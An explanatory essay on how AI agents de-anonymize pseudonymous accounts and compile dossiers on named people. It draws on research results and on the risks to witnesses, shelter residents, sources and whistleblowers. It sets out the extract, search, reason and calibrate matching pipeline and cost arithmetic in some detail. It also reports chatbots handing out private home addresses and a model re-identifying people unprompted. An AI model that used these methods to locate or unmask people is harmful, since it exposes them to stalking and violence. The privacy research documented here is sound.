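# AI De-anonymization and the Institutions That Depend on People Being Hard to Find

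## What is practical obscurity, and who depends on it?

Practical obscurity is the protection a person gets when information about her is hard to find or piece together, even though nobody keeps it secret. Witness protection programs, domestic-violence shelters, journalists with confidential sources, whistleblower channels and undercover police units all rely on it to some degree. They also keep secrets, such as a locked list of names, but the people they hide still work, rent homes and send children to school, which leaves traces these institutions don't control. De-anonymization means using such traces to identify the person behind an anonymous text, account, image or record. This used to take a skilled investigator many hours. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read, write and reason, can now do part of the work. An AI agent, a language model that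 searches the web, uses tools and takes many steps on its own, can sometimes do all of it.

Suppose a nurse leaves a violent husband and rents a flat in a town two hours away. No directory lists her new address, and she has told only her sister. The town's swim club posts race results with her daughter's first name and year of birth. A clinic's staff page shows the nurse's face beside a shortened name. A neighbor has posted photographs of a street party online, and the mother and daughter appear at the edge of one. None of these pages contains the address, but anyone who found all three and realized they concern one family would know which street to watch.

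Her safety depends on her husband not doing that work. No known study has tested AI search on people in her position. Researchers have tested it on volunteers and ordinary accounts, so any conclusion about people in hiding is an inference from those results.

### How courts came to recognize it

Practical obscurity entered American law through a dispute over criminal records. The FBI compiles "rap sheets" on millions of people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, requested one man's rap sheet under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. A state crime commission had linked his family's company to organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The requesters wanted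 only the entries that were already public somewhere, and an appeals court sided with them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) and let the FBI keep the rap sheet private.

In a passage quoted in Hartzog and Stutzman's *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), the Court saw a "vast difference" between records found through a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It also reasoned that if the entries had been freely available, nobody would have needed to file a request for them. The U.S. Department of Justice's guide for federal agencies, *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), explains that under the decision an agency may not consider who is asking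 or why, so "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". This matters to anyone in hiding, because a records office that must treat all requesters alike cannot release a file to a reporter and refuse it to a stalker.

The Supreme Court's decision covers only what federal agencies release under one statute. It does not stop a private person from going from courthouse to courthouse to collect records. Some scholars also reject its logic. Jane Kirtley, whom Hartzog and Stutzman cite, argued that moving data from paper to a computer changes the time and effort needed to retrieve it but should not change whether it is public. The disagreement is over whether "public" describes the information itself or how hard it is to get. Several state courts have sided with the Supreme Court. In 2008 Michigan's highest court let a university withhold employees' home addresses and phone numbers, although many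 of them were probably in the phone book. Courts have given less weight to obscurity on the internet. In 2002 a federal court in Puerto Rico ruled that whoever puts a photograph on a website makes it public, even if the page is still under construction.

European law reached a similar result through data protection. A Spanish lawyer complained that a Google search for his name brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about his debts. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even where the newspaper's page is lawful and stays online. The judges were concerned that searching a name gives any user a structured overview of that person. Hartzog and Selinger, in *Google Can't Forget You, But It Should Make You Hard to Find*, took the ruling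 as a reason to talk about preserving obscurity, since no search engine can make the world forget. The remedy affects only searches for the name, so someone who starts with a different clue can still find the page.

American courts have applied related reasoning to people's movements. Under the "mosaic theory", collecting facts over a long period can amount to a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if anyone could have observed each fact separately (summarized in Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*). For example, any passer-by may see a car outside a clinic, but a month of such sightings shows where the driver sleeps, worships and gets medical care. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so the theory doesn't protect the nurse from her husband.

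### What a searcher has to have

Hartzog and Stutzman tried to turn the courts' loose idea into a test for information online. They define information as obscure if its context lacks one or more of four factors needed to discover or understand it. Search visibility means a search engine can find the information. Unprotected access means no password or privacy setting restricts it. Identification means something ties the information to a particular person, and clarity means an outsider can make sense of it. A blog that only invited readers can open, and that search engines do not index, lacks two of the factors and comes close to complete obscurity. A Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph is only slightly obscure.

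The swim club's results are visible and open to everyone. Weak identification protects the nurse there, because the page gives only a first name and a year of birth. The street-party photograph lacks clarity, so a stranger sees only a crowd. Both protections depend on the reader's ability, so language models can weaken them. A model cannot read a page behind a password it does not have, but it can recognize that two vague pages fit together. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) stresses that its systems used the same signals a skilled investigator would notice. The systems found them at much lower cost.

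Hartzog and Stutzman wrote that doctrines other than obscurity, such as confidentiality or anonymity, should protect information that could cause "significant and irreparable harm if plucked from obscurity". The nurse's address is that kind of information. A shelter or a court can keep the address confidential, but nobody can keep her job, her face and her daughter's hobbies confidential without confining her and her daughter to the flat.

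### Counting the people someone could be

The anonymity set is the group of people who could be the hidden person, given what the searcher knows. Bits are a convenient measure of its size, since each bit of information cuts the group in half. Halving the world's 8 billion people about 33 times leaves one person, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. A fact that is true of a share *s* of the people still in the group provides log₂(1/*s*) bits, so rare facts narrow the group more than common ones.

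Suppose the nurse also posts on a parenting forum under a pseudonym, a stable name that is not her legal one. Over several months, her posts mention five ordinary things. The shares below are invented but plausible.

| What the posts give away | Share of the remaining group | People left | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain town of 50,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 50,000 | 17.3 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 25,000 | 1.0 |
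| Is 38 years old | 1 in 80 | about 310 | 6.3 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 25 | about 12 | 4.6 |
| Moved there this year | 1 in 10 | about 1 | 3.3 |

Each share has to be calculated from the people still in the group. Most nurses are women, so someone who already knew "nurse" would gain less from learning "woman." The facts needed also depend on who is searching, and a stranger needs all five. Her husband already knows that she is a 38-year-old nurse who left this year, so the posts would make him suspect that the account is hers, and he would then learn the town from them.

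Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can be enough to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the U.S. population, an estimate that Lermen and colleagues cite as the classic result. Eighty years of birthdays and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, so in a zip code of 10,000 people, most residents have a combination nobody else there shares. People can also be identified by their movements. In one mobile-phone dataset, four points in place and time singled out 95% of the people.

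In the best-known demonstration on real data, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used film ratings that Netflix had released for a prize contest with subscribers' names removed. They compared these ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method scored how similar two sets of ratings were, took the closest match if its score was high enough, and otherwise made no guess. A handful of film preferences could be enough to link a subscriber to a public profile.

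Even so, such attacks did not affect most pseudonymous accounts. They needed structured data, which forum posts are not. Identifying someone from posts took a skilled person reading everything, which investigators reserved for valuable targets. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) write in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* that the same barrier protected location records, and they conclude from a feasibility study that AI agents fundamentally change the threat.

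### When a search is worth making

Whether anyone bothers to narrow the set down depends on the price. As a rough rule, a search is worth making when the chance of success (*p*), multiplied by what success is worth to the searcher (*V*), exceeds the cost (*C*):

*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose finding a former business partner is worth $1,000 to someone, and a search has a one-in-ten chance of success. The expected gain is $100, so the search does not happen if an investigator charges $900. In the test by Paleka and colleagues on consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. At that ratio the same search costs $50, which is less than the expected gain.

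A 2013 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society described how obscurity used to protect people. Competent, determined searchers with the right tools could always succeed, but the effort required deterred the less committed. That was enough protection for most people, because few of their enemies were determined.

For people in hiding, cheaper search probably changes more when the pursuer is a violent husband than when it is a criminal organization. An organization that wants to silence a witness puts *V* so high that it would have paid for investigators at the old price, so cheap search helps it mainly by raising *p*. A violent husband may want to find his wife just as badly, but with a few hundred dollars, no training and no contacts, he could not pay *C* at all, however large *V* was. Some people in his position already had a way around this problem. *When Privacy Becomes a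 Weapon* (2026), a study of 18 victims of doxxing (the hostile publication of personal details) in mainland China, includes a participant whose ex-partner reportedly had contacts who could buy a person's entire profile for a few thousand yuan. Other participants described harm from scattered fragments, some already public, after someone combined them and passed them to a hostile audience.

A low price also lets people search repeatedly. If each monthly search has a 5% chance of success, independent of earlier searches because new traces keep appearing, the chance of at least one success within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Few people would pay an investigator for 24 searches. People in hiding often have to stay hidden for much longer than two years.

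### Precision and recall

Researchers who test these systems report precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall, the share correctly matched out of everyone the system could have matched. Suppose a system tries to name ten people who post under pseudonyms, using a list that contains all ten. It names only five of them and gets four right, so its precision is 80% (four out of five) and its recall is 40% (four out of ten). If its operator sets it to guess more freely, it might name all ten and get six right, which puts both figures at 60%.

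The example assumes that everyone is on the list. Lermen and colleagues make the same assumption in most of their experiments, and they point out that when a true match is unlikely to exist, almost any guess will be wrong. The system cannot find a person who has left no traces, but it may wrongly identify a stranger who resembles her.

A searcher who can check each result can tolerate more errors. Someone unmasking thousands of forum users cannot verify every name, so he needs a system that is rarely wrong. A man looking for his wife can drive past five addresses in an afternoon, so a system that is wrong four times out of five could still lead him to her.

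### The five institutions

| Institution | What it hides | From whom | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness protection | The link between old and new name, and the new address | The people the witness testified against, and their associates | Murder or injury of the witness or relatives; other witnesses refuse to testify |
| Domestic-violence shelters | The address of the shelter and of a resident's later home | A violent partner or ex-partner, and anyone helping him | Stalking, assault or murder; the shelter may have to move |
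| Journalists' confidential sources | Who supplied the information | The employer, government or group in the story | Dismissal, prosecution or violence; other sources stay silent |
| Whistleblower channels | Who wrote the report | The accused managers and colleagues | Retaliation at work; fewer people report wrongdoing |
| Undercover work | The officer's real name and employer | The group the officer has joined | Violence against the officer; collapse of the investigation |

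The searcher starts with different information in each row. The husband knows a name and wants a location. A gang that doubts a new member has a face and a life story, and wants the real name. A company hunting a whistleblower has a text and a staff list. If only twelve employees had seen the document, the anonymity set starts at twelve, and 3.6 bits of information are enough to pick one out, which a turn of phrase or a date of leave might supply.

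Most of these searchers start out knowing more than the AI systems in published tests. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent a description based on each forum account's posts, without names or other direct identifiers. An ex-husband could add a maiden name, a sister's town, a child's allergy and ten years of photographs. Such tests may therefore understate the danger to someone like the nurse, though they may also overstate it. The forum users in that test had linked their accounts to their real names, a link the researchers then removed, and a woman in hiding is likely to be more careful.

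## Can AI link an anonymous account to a real person?

AI can often link an anonymous account to a real person if the owner has written a good deal about herself under the pseudonym and also appears online under her real name. The success rate depends heavily on how much she has written and how many other people the system must distinguish her from. The most detailed evidence comes from a February 2026 paper in which Lermen and colleagues measured both effects on accounts with known owners.

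To link an account to a person, someone has to work out what kind of person wrote the posts and then find the real person who fits. Language models could do the first step by 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues showed that they could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. AutoProfiler, a system that Yuntao Du and colleagues described in 2025, extracted such traits from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched. Lermen and colleagues automated that search.

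### An agent with a search engine

In their simplest test, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of someone and let it search the web. They used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public bio. Testing on truly anonymous accounts would have exposed the owners, and the researchers would have had no way to check the answers. A language model wrote each description by summarizing the user's posts and deleting details that led directly to the owner, such as names, personal websites and account handles. It left in broader facts, including universities, hobbies, age and the names of colleagues. The agent then searched, compared what it found with the description, and either named a person or gave up.

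The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 and wrongly named 25 (67% recall at 90% precision), and gave up on nearly all the others. A run cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit, a site of topic forums. Among 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, it got 13 right and 5 wrong. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their résumés, it got 9 right and 1 wrong. Once the direct identifiers were removed, many of these job-seekers' posts discussed software in general terms and mentioned no employer or project to search for.

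### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify people in the 125 interviews with scientists, whose names were not known. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed at least one published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched each interview and rated its own confidence.

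Seven interviews received the top rating. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches. Some led to a thesis, which identifies the speaker because it has one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice to a team. The interviewer first asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, and its follow-up questions drew out enough detail to make the work easy to recognize. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

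Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, those who had talked about past research. It named 11 people and refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers rejected two of the names because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They accepted the other nine, which is 27% of the 33 scientists and 7% of all 125. No answer key exists for these interviews, so both studies rely on people judging that a match is too detailed to be a coincidence. Lermen and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study.

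In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most of the added interviews were with the general workforce. The lower rate would make sense if scientists were identified largely through their publications, although the methods also differed.

Li had told Anthropic about the problem within a day of the release. The company replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". So some of the scientists may not have minded being recognized.

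### How the four-stage method works

An agent searching the open web produces one result per person, so researchers can't tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. To measure the parts separately, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that looks for the same person in two fixed collections of profiles. It works in four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

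In the extract stage, a language model reads someone's posts and writes a short list of facts about that person. It favors unusual facts that are unlikely to change, since common ones, such as being married or playing video games, would hardly narrow the search. A made-up example in the paper describes a pediatric nurse in a small Canadian town who keeps pythons and brews mead.

The search stage turns each list into an embedding, a sequence of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Comparing embeddings is fast, so the system can rank tens of thousands of candidates by similarity to the target and keep only the closest. The true match is usually on this shortlist, but the top-ranked candidate is often wrong. In one of the Reddit tests, the true match ranked first for about 60% of targets and in the top 15 for about 80%.

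In the reason stage, a language model then reads the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate. In some versions, a stronger model checks that choice. The paper illustrates this with reviews of an invented film. The target gives the film seven out of ten and praises one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gives it eight and mentions great visuals, and another gives it six and raves about the same actor on the same rooftop. Both scores are one point from the target's, but a model that reads the text picks the second candidate, since two people are unlikely to share those details by chance.

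Finally, the calibrate stage attaches a confidence score to each proposed match. The operator chooses the balance between precision and recall by setting a minimum score, below which the system makes no guess. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the scores with a tournament. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and picked the more plausible one, and after many rounds the system had ranked all of them.

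All of this relies on what people write about. Their writing style is another clue, and Lermen and colleagues suggest combining it with their method in future work.

For comparison, they adapted the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on the Netflix ratings. In the LinkedIn test it describes each person by a fixed list of 332 possible attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and scores the overlap between two people:

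similarity(*a*, *b*) = (sum of *w* over attributes they share) / (sum of *w* over attributes either one has)

The weight *w* of an attribute is 1/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of people who have it. An attribute shared by ten people counts nearly four times as much as one shared by 10,000. Anything not on the list of 332 gets no weight, however unusual it is.

### Matching accounts in bulk

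The first large experiment started from a known person and looked for that person's pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News, which contained the right account for every profile. As before, the account owners had publicly linked the two accounts themselves, and the researchers had removed those links.

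Another experiment tested whether people remain recognizable over time. It took Reddit users with at least three years of activity and split each user's comments into an earlier and a later part, discarding a year of comments in between. Each part had at least 100 comments. The system had to match 5,000 earlier parts against a pool of 10,000 later parts.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, recall at 90% precision | Same, at 99% precision | Reddit over time, recall at 90% precision | Same, at 99% precision |
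|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With the tournament added | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The reasoning stage made the largest difference in the LinkedIn test, especially when the researchers required near-certainty. The tournament helped more on the Reddit histories, but it needs a large batch of targets to compare with one another. It is therefore useful for unmasking thousands of users, but not for finding one particular person.

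The 45.1% figure is somewhat uncertain because, at 99% precision, it rests on about 445 right answers and only about four wrong ones, so one or two more errors can change it a lot. A separate analysis in the same paper, on the same pool of 89,000, gives 33.0% at 99% precision. At 90% precision the two analyses agree closely, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

A third experiment shows how much matching depends on the amount of text. It used 9,781 Reddit users who had written both in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts and kept only the film reviews, a fairly harmless kind of personal information. Every user had mentioned at least one of the same films in both sets, and almost half had only one in common. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users with one film in common, 8.4% of those with two to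 four, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of the 241 users with ten or more.

### How the number of candidates matters

Recall falls as the pool grows, because more people happen to resemble the target. In the LinkedIn test at 90% precision, recall was 90% with 10 candidates, 68.3% with 1,000, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with all 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

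recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

*N* is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase lowers recall by about nine percentage points. If this trend continues, recall would be about 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. Nobody has run the test at those sizes, and the researchers call a similar projection for Reddit coarse.

Results for small candidate pools matter more for people in hiding, because a pursuer who knows the person can rule out most candidates before using the system.

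### When the person has no account to find

Every bulk result so far comes from a pool that contained a true match for every target, and a real searcher cannot count on that.

At 90% precision, the system has 54.2% recall. If 1,000 people with LinkedIn profiles all had an account in the pool, it would find the right account for 542 of them, name a wrong account for about 60 (6%), and make no guess for the rest. If only 100 of them had an account in the pool, and the system still guessed wrongly for 6% of all 1,000, it would return 54 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 47%. If only 10 had an account, it would return about 5 right answers and 60 wrong ones.

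The constant 6% is an assumption made for this example. Lermen and colleagues analyzed the problem more carefully with a formula that separates two kinds of mistake:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*F* + (1 − π)*G*)

In this formula, π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool, and *R* is recall. *F* is the share of targets with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account, and *G* is the share of targets without a match for whom it still names someone. The example above sets both *F* and *G* to 6%.

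To measure *G*, the researchers took the Reddit histories they had split by time and added 5,000 users with no counterpart in the pool. As matches became rarer, they raised the minimum confidence to hold precision at 90% and let recall fall. Recall leveled off at about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. At that level, the example with 100 matchable people would produce 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, compared with 54 right and 60 wrong at the careless setting. The researchers ran this analysis only on the Reddit histories and only for the versions without the tournament.

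The 9% figure is much better supported when π is high than when it is low. To keep 90% precision when one target in 10,000 has a match, the system could wrongly name somebody for only about one in a million people with no match. A test with 5,000 such people cannot measure a rate that low, because even if a strict setting produces no wrong guesses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, precision would stay near 90% if one target in ten had a match, but nearly every answer would be wrong if one in 10,000 did. A police force or company that ran thousands of names through such a system, few of which had real matches, could end up accusing mostly innocent people.

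### Tests by other researchers

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), researchers at Virginia Tech and the consulting firm Accenture, tested AI agents on the Netflix data. They drew samples of 1,000 subscribers, gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some of the stars and dates deliberately altered, and asked it to find that subscriber's full record. With only two ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0–60.2% for the original method. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 succeeded in 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time.

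The old method works very well on tables of ratings but found almost nobody in forum posts. Language models help in large part because they can read messy text, though GPT-5 also did better on tables when there were few clues.

Ko and colleagues also used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with users' names removed. They discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, and selected 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of these, an agent with web access produced a name that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Because they chose histories rich in clues, the success rate is a poor guide to how many AOL users could be identified. But the result shows that people can become identifiable from searches made two decades ago, which would also link their names to their searches about illness,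 debt and family trouble.

AI can also identify people when nobody asks it to. In one study, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 constructed cases while doing an ordinary analysis task.

Wen and Li built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit forum where users invite questions. They collected facts from web pages those people had linked to and had a language model write fictional interviews based on those facts. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. The best five of 15 setups named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Counting only answers that the models marked as high-confidence raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six best search-enabled setups. An attacker can therefore discard most wrong answers without checking them.

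Even without web access, three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% of the people, evidently from what they had learned in training. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that the models in their own study might also have memorized posts from Reddit or Hacker News. They argued that memorization alone could not explain their results, because giving a model more time to reason improved them. Memorization is probably a greater danger to a witness whose trial made the news than to someone who has never had any publicity.

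Removing names helped only a little. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and ran them through standard software that masks names, places and similar terms. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. A job description combined with a project and a period of years was often enough. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still gave the right name.

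Lermen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues, who found that even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. Models have improved a great deal since. Of the 143 people in Wen and Li's sample, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 identified 42% with web search, and a July 2026 model identified 95%.

### What carries over to people in hiding

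CyberScoop noted that the owners of the study's test accounts had not been trying to limit what others could learn about them. Lermen and colleagues expect such profiles to be easier to match than average, so their recall figures are probably too high for people who are careful about what they reveal. One commenter on their online summary called the Anthropic interviews the closest thing to a proper test. Wen and Li say their figures do not estimate the risk to the general population either.

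Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, since a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary profiles. Precision could still be much worse. Suppose all 1,000 targets had an account, but so few wrote openly that the system found only 54 of them. If it still made 60 wrong guesses, more than half of its answers would be wrong, just as when most targets had no account. Wrong answers can also endanger other people, since a violent man who trusts one may go after a stranger. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in a model's search results and the model chose someone else, it named a specific wrong individual in 81.6% of cases.

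Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told Hart, in an interview for *AI tools can unmask anonymous accounts*, that the systems "remain far from what humans can do" and that the experiments used carefully prepared data under laboratory conditions. Rocher also pointed out that Bitcoin's inventor remains unidentified after more than a decade, and that whistleblowers can still reach journalists without being exposed. The authors would not tell Hart whether they had tried the system outside the study.

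The comparison with humans now looks weaker, at least when the searcher starts with a name, because the agents Paleka and colleagues tested kept up with professional investigators. The Bitcoin example still shows that a very careful writer can evade many determined searchers. Most people in hiding can't be that careful, because they have jobs and children and want to talk to someone.

An agent's success depends heavily on what the web holds about the person. In Wen and Li's tests, the models identified the right person 91.2% of the time once a page naming that person appeared in the search results. Even the best setup found such a page for only 53.3% of the interviews. A woman hiding from her husband may have no page under her new name, which gives an agent little to find. But her old name may appear on many pages, and if an agent links her new pseudonymous account to it, her posts can give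 her husband the other information he needs to find her.

The Reddit histories split by time come closest to that situation. The earlier part of each history corresponds to an old account that the husband knows, and the later part to a new one that she opened after leaving. He has a single target, so he could not use the tournament, and the system's 47.8% recall without it is the better guide. The people in that test had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap and no reason to change how they posted. Someone who has fled will probably write and disclose less. But the system relies on lasting traits, and moving to another town does not change a woman's profession, her children, her illnesses or most of her hobbies.

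## What can an AI agent find out about someone whose name is known?

Given a name and enough detail to rule out namesakes, an AI agent can often find a person's relatives, past relationships and travels, and sometimes a home address. This kind of search starts from a known identity, which the systems in the previous section had to work out. A violent ex-husband, for example, knows who his former wife is and wants to find out where she lives now. The most detailed measurements of this kind of search come from Paleka and colleagues, who published two experiments on December 1, 2026. In one, volunteers each judged a dossier, a written profile that an agent had compiled about them from many sources. In the other, the agent competed with professional investigators.

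### Dossiers on volunteers

The agent uses only sources that anyone can query online, including social media, public registers, websites, photographs, commercial databases and services that search leaked data. It has no access to closed government or company systems. With almost no human help, it searches, compares what it finds, tests its guesses against further sources and writes the dossier.

The researchers ran the agent on about 140 people who had agreed to take part. According to Antipov (2026), *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian security news site's summary of the paper, the average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Of the volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and answered a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average and reported a median of 11 surprising findings.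 About 80% found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover, and 27% saw a potential for serious harm in the contents.

The readers also guessed how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier. The median guess was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that any professional could do it. These guesses are weak evidence because most people have never investigated anyone. The accuracy ratings are more reliable because the readers were judging claims about their own lives. However, about 50 volunteers did not finish the questionnaire, and we don't know how they would have rated their dossiers.

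### How harmless traces combine

Some of the most striking findings came from combining facts that revealed nothing on their own. The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which was made up of the abbreviated street name and the house number. He did not think the address was recorded anywhere online, and wrote that the agent "must have puzzled it out by itself".

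Such a clue can be harmless for years and then suddenly give someone away, as an invented example shows. Suppose the abbreviation in a man's domain fits 500 streets in a country, which leaves 500 possible houses, one on each street. Suppose also that his village has 400 homes. If only one street in the village fits the abbreviation, the domain and the village together identify his house. Someone who checks each page separately for anything that reveals his address will find nothing wrong with either.

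Dates can combine in the same way. For another volunteer, the agent dated a past relationship to 2017–2019 and noted that the current one might go back to 2017. Neither date alone suggested an affair, but the volunteer confirmed that the relationships had overlapped and called it an infidelity "I thought was well hidden". A similar comparison could connect a nurse who left a hospital in March with one who appeared on a clinic's staff page in May, although the researchers did not test that.

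The agent also used obscure technical traces. Published code often includes the time zone of the programmer's computer with every saved change, and the agent used this to infer where people had been. It also guessed web addresses under a known domain until it found one that existed. An investigator who charges by the hour has to choose which of these faint leads to follow, while an agent can follow many more of them for the same money.

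### People who post nothing

One volunteer's dossier named her father, a colonel, and gave the number of his children. She had not expected it to link her to him, "since neither of us ever wrote this publicly". Another described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. A third mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. Antipov notes that some surprising findings came from information that relatives or acquaintances had left online.

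A person's own caution does little against this kind of exposure. A woman in hiding can delete all her accounts, but not her mother's holiday photographs, a cousin's wedding page, or a funeral notice that lists the surviving children and the towns they live in. The volunteers' relatives were in a similar position, because the volunteers had agreed to an investigation and the agent reported on their families as well.

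The risk grows with the number of people who know where the nurse moved. Suppose 20 friends and relatives know the town, and each has a 3% chance per year of leaving an online trace that reveals it. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such trace within a year is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The 3% is invented, and a trace does harm only if the searcher finds it, but her husband knows the names of most of these people because they were his in-laws.

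Relatives also carry information about her on their phones. Mickens and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a system called Priva-See that imitates what an advertising company could learn from the photos, calendar, contacts and location that phone apps ask to use. A language model analyzed data from 465 participants and drew invasive conclusions about them, even though it had access to only part of what was on each phone. It could often do the same for people in the participants' social circles, although it was sometimes wrong. Nothing on those phones was public, so an agent like those that wrote the dossiers would not have access to it. That could change if an app company sold the data or had a breach.

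### The comparison with professional investigators

To compare the agent with people, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering family, romantic relationships, home and other parts of their lives. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, so the study compared an agent working alone with professionals who could also use AI.

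| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | about 55% | about $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7 |

The last column is calculated from the others, using an average of 12.6 questions per person (88 questions about seven people). Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per person, at roughly $19 each. The agent found the easy answers first, but even the harder ones cost less than half as much as the investigators' average answer. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

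Seven people are a small sample. The margin of error on each percentage would be about ten points either way if the 88 questions were independent, but the true margin is wider because all dozen or so questions about a person are easier to answer if that person is very active online. The agent would almost certainly still be much cheaper in a bigger study, given the 18 to 1 price difference, though the ratio could change a good deal.

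The investigators in the experiment also had to work without some of their best methods. They could not interview anyone, visit a place or consult certain sources that exist only offline. These methods matter most when a person has left few traces online but a neighbor may remember the name on a removal van. The results therefore show that agents are cheap and good at online research, but not that they find missing people better than an investigator who can also work offline. A husband, however, can question some people himself and use an agent for the online research he lacks the skill to do.

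An investigator can also refuse a job after learning that the client wants the address of a wife who fled him. An agent has no such check unless its developer has built one in, and it has no professional license that a regulator could revoke.

### What the low price makes possible

The $16 and $70 are running costs and leave out the work of building the agent. The researchers did not release it, citing the potential for misuse, so a man with no technical training cannot download it, but he may not need it. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for the home addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current addresses for at least 10 of them in response to very simple requests. Sherman, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group,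 links the problem to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records such as addresses and phone numbers. If a broker already lists an address, finding it takes no chain of inference and almost no money.

A low price also lets a searcher profile whole groups. At $100 each, an AI agent's dossiers on 10,000 people would cost about $1 million. If the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours per dossier is right, human investigators would need 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people, and would cost about $21.6 million at $72 an hour. A government could pay either sum, but it would struggle to hire and manage the investigators, and some of them might reveal the project. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, governments and others would gain unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

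Smaller groups could also afford to have AI agents compile dossiers. A criminal organization that suspects an informer among 40 associates could get a dossier on each of them for about $4,000, compared with about $86,000 if people did the work. It could then investigate all 40 without first having to decide whom to suspect.

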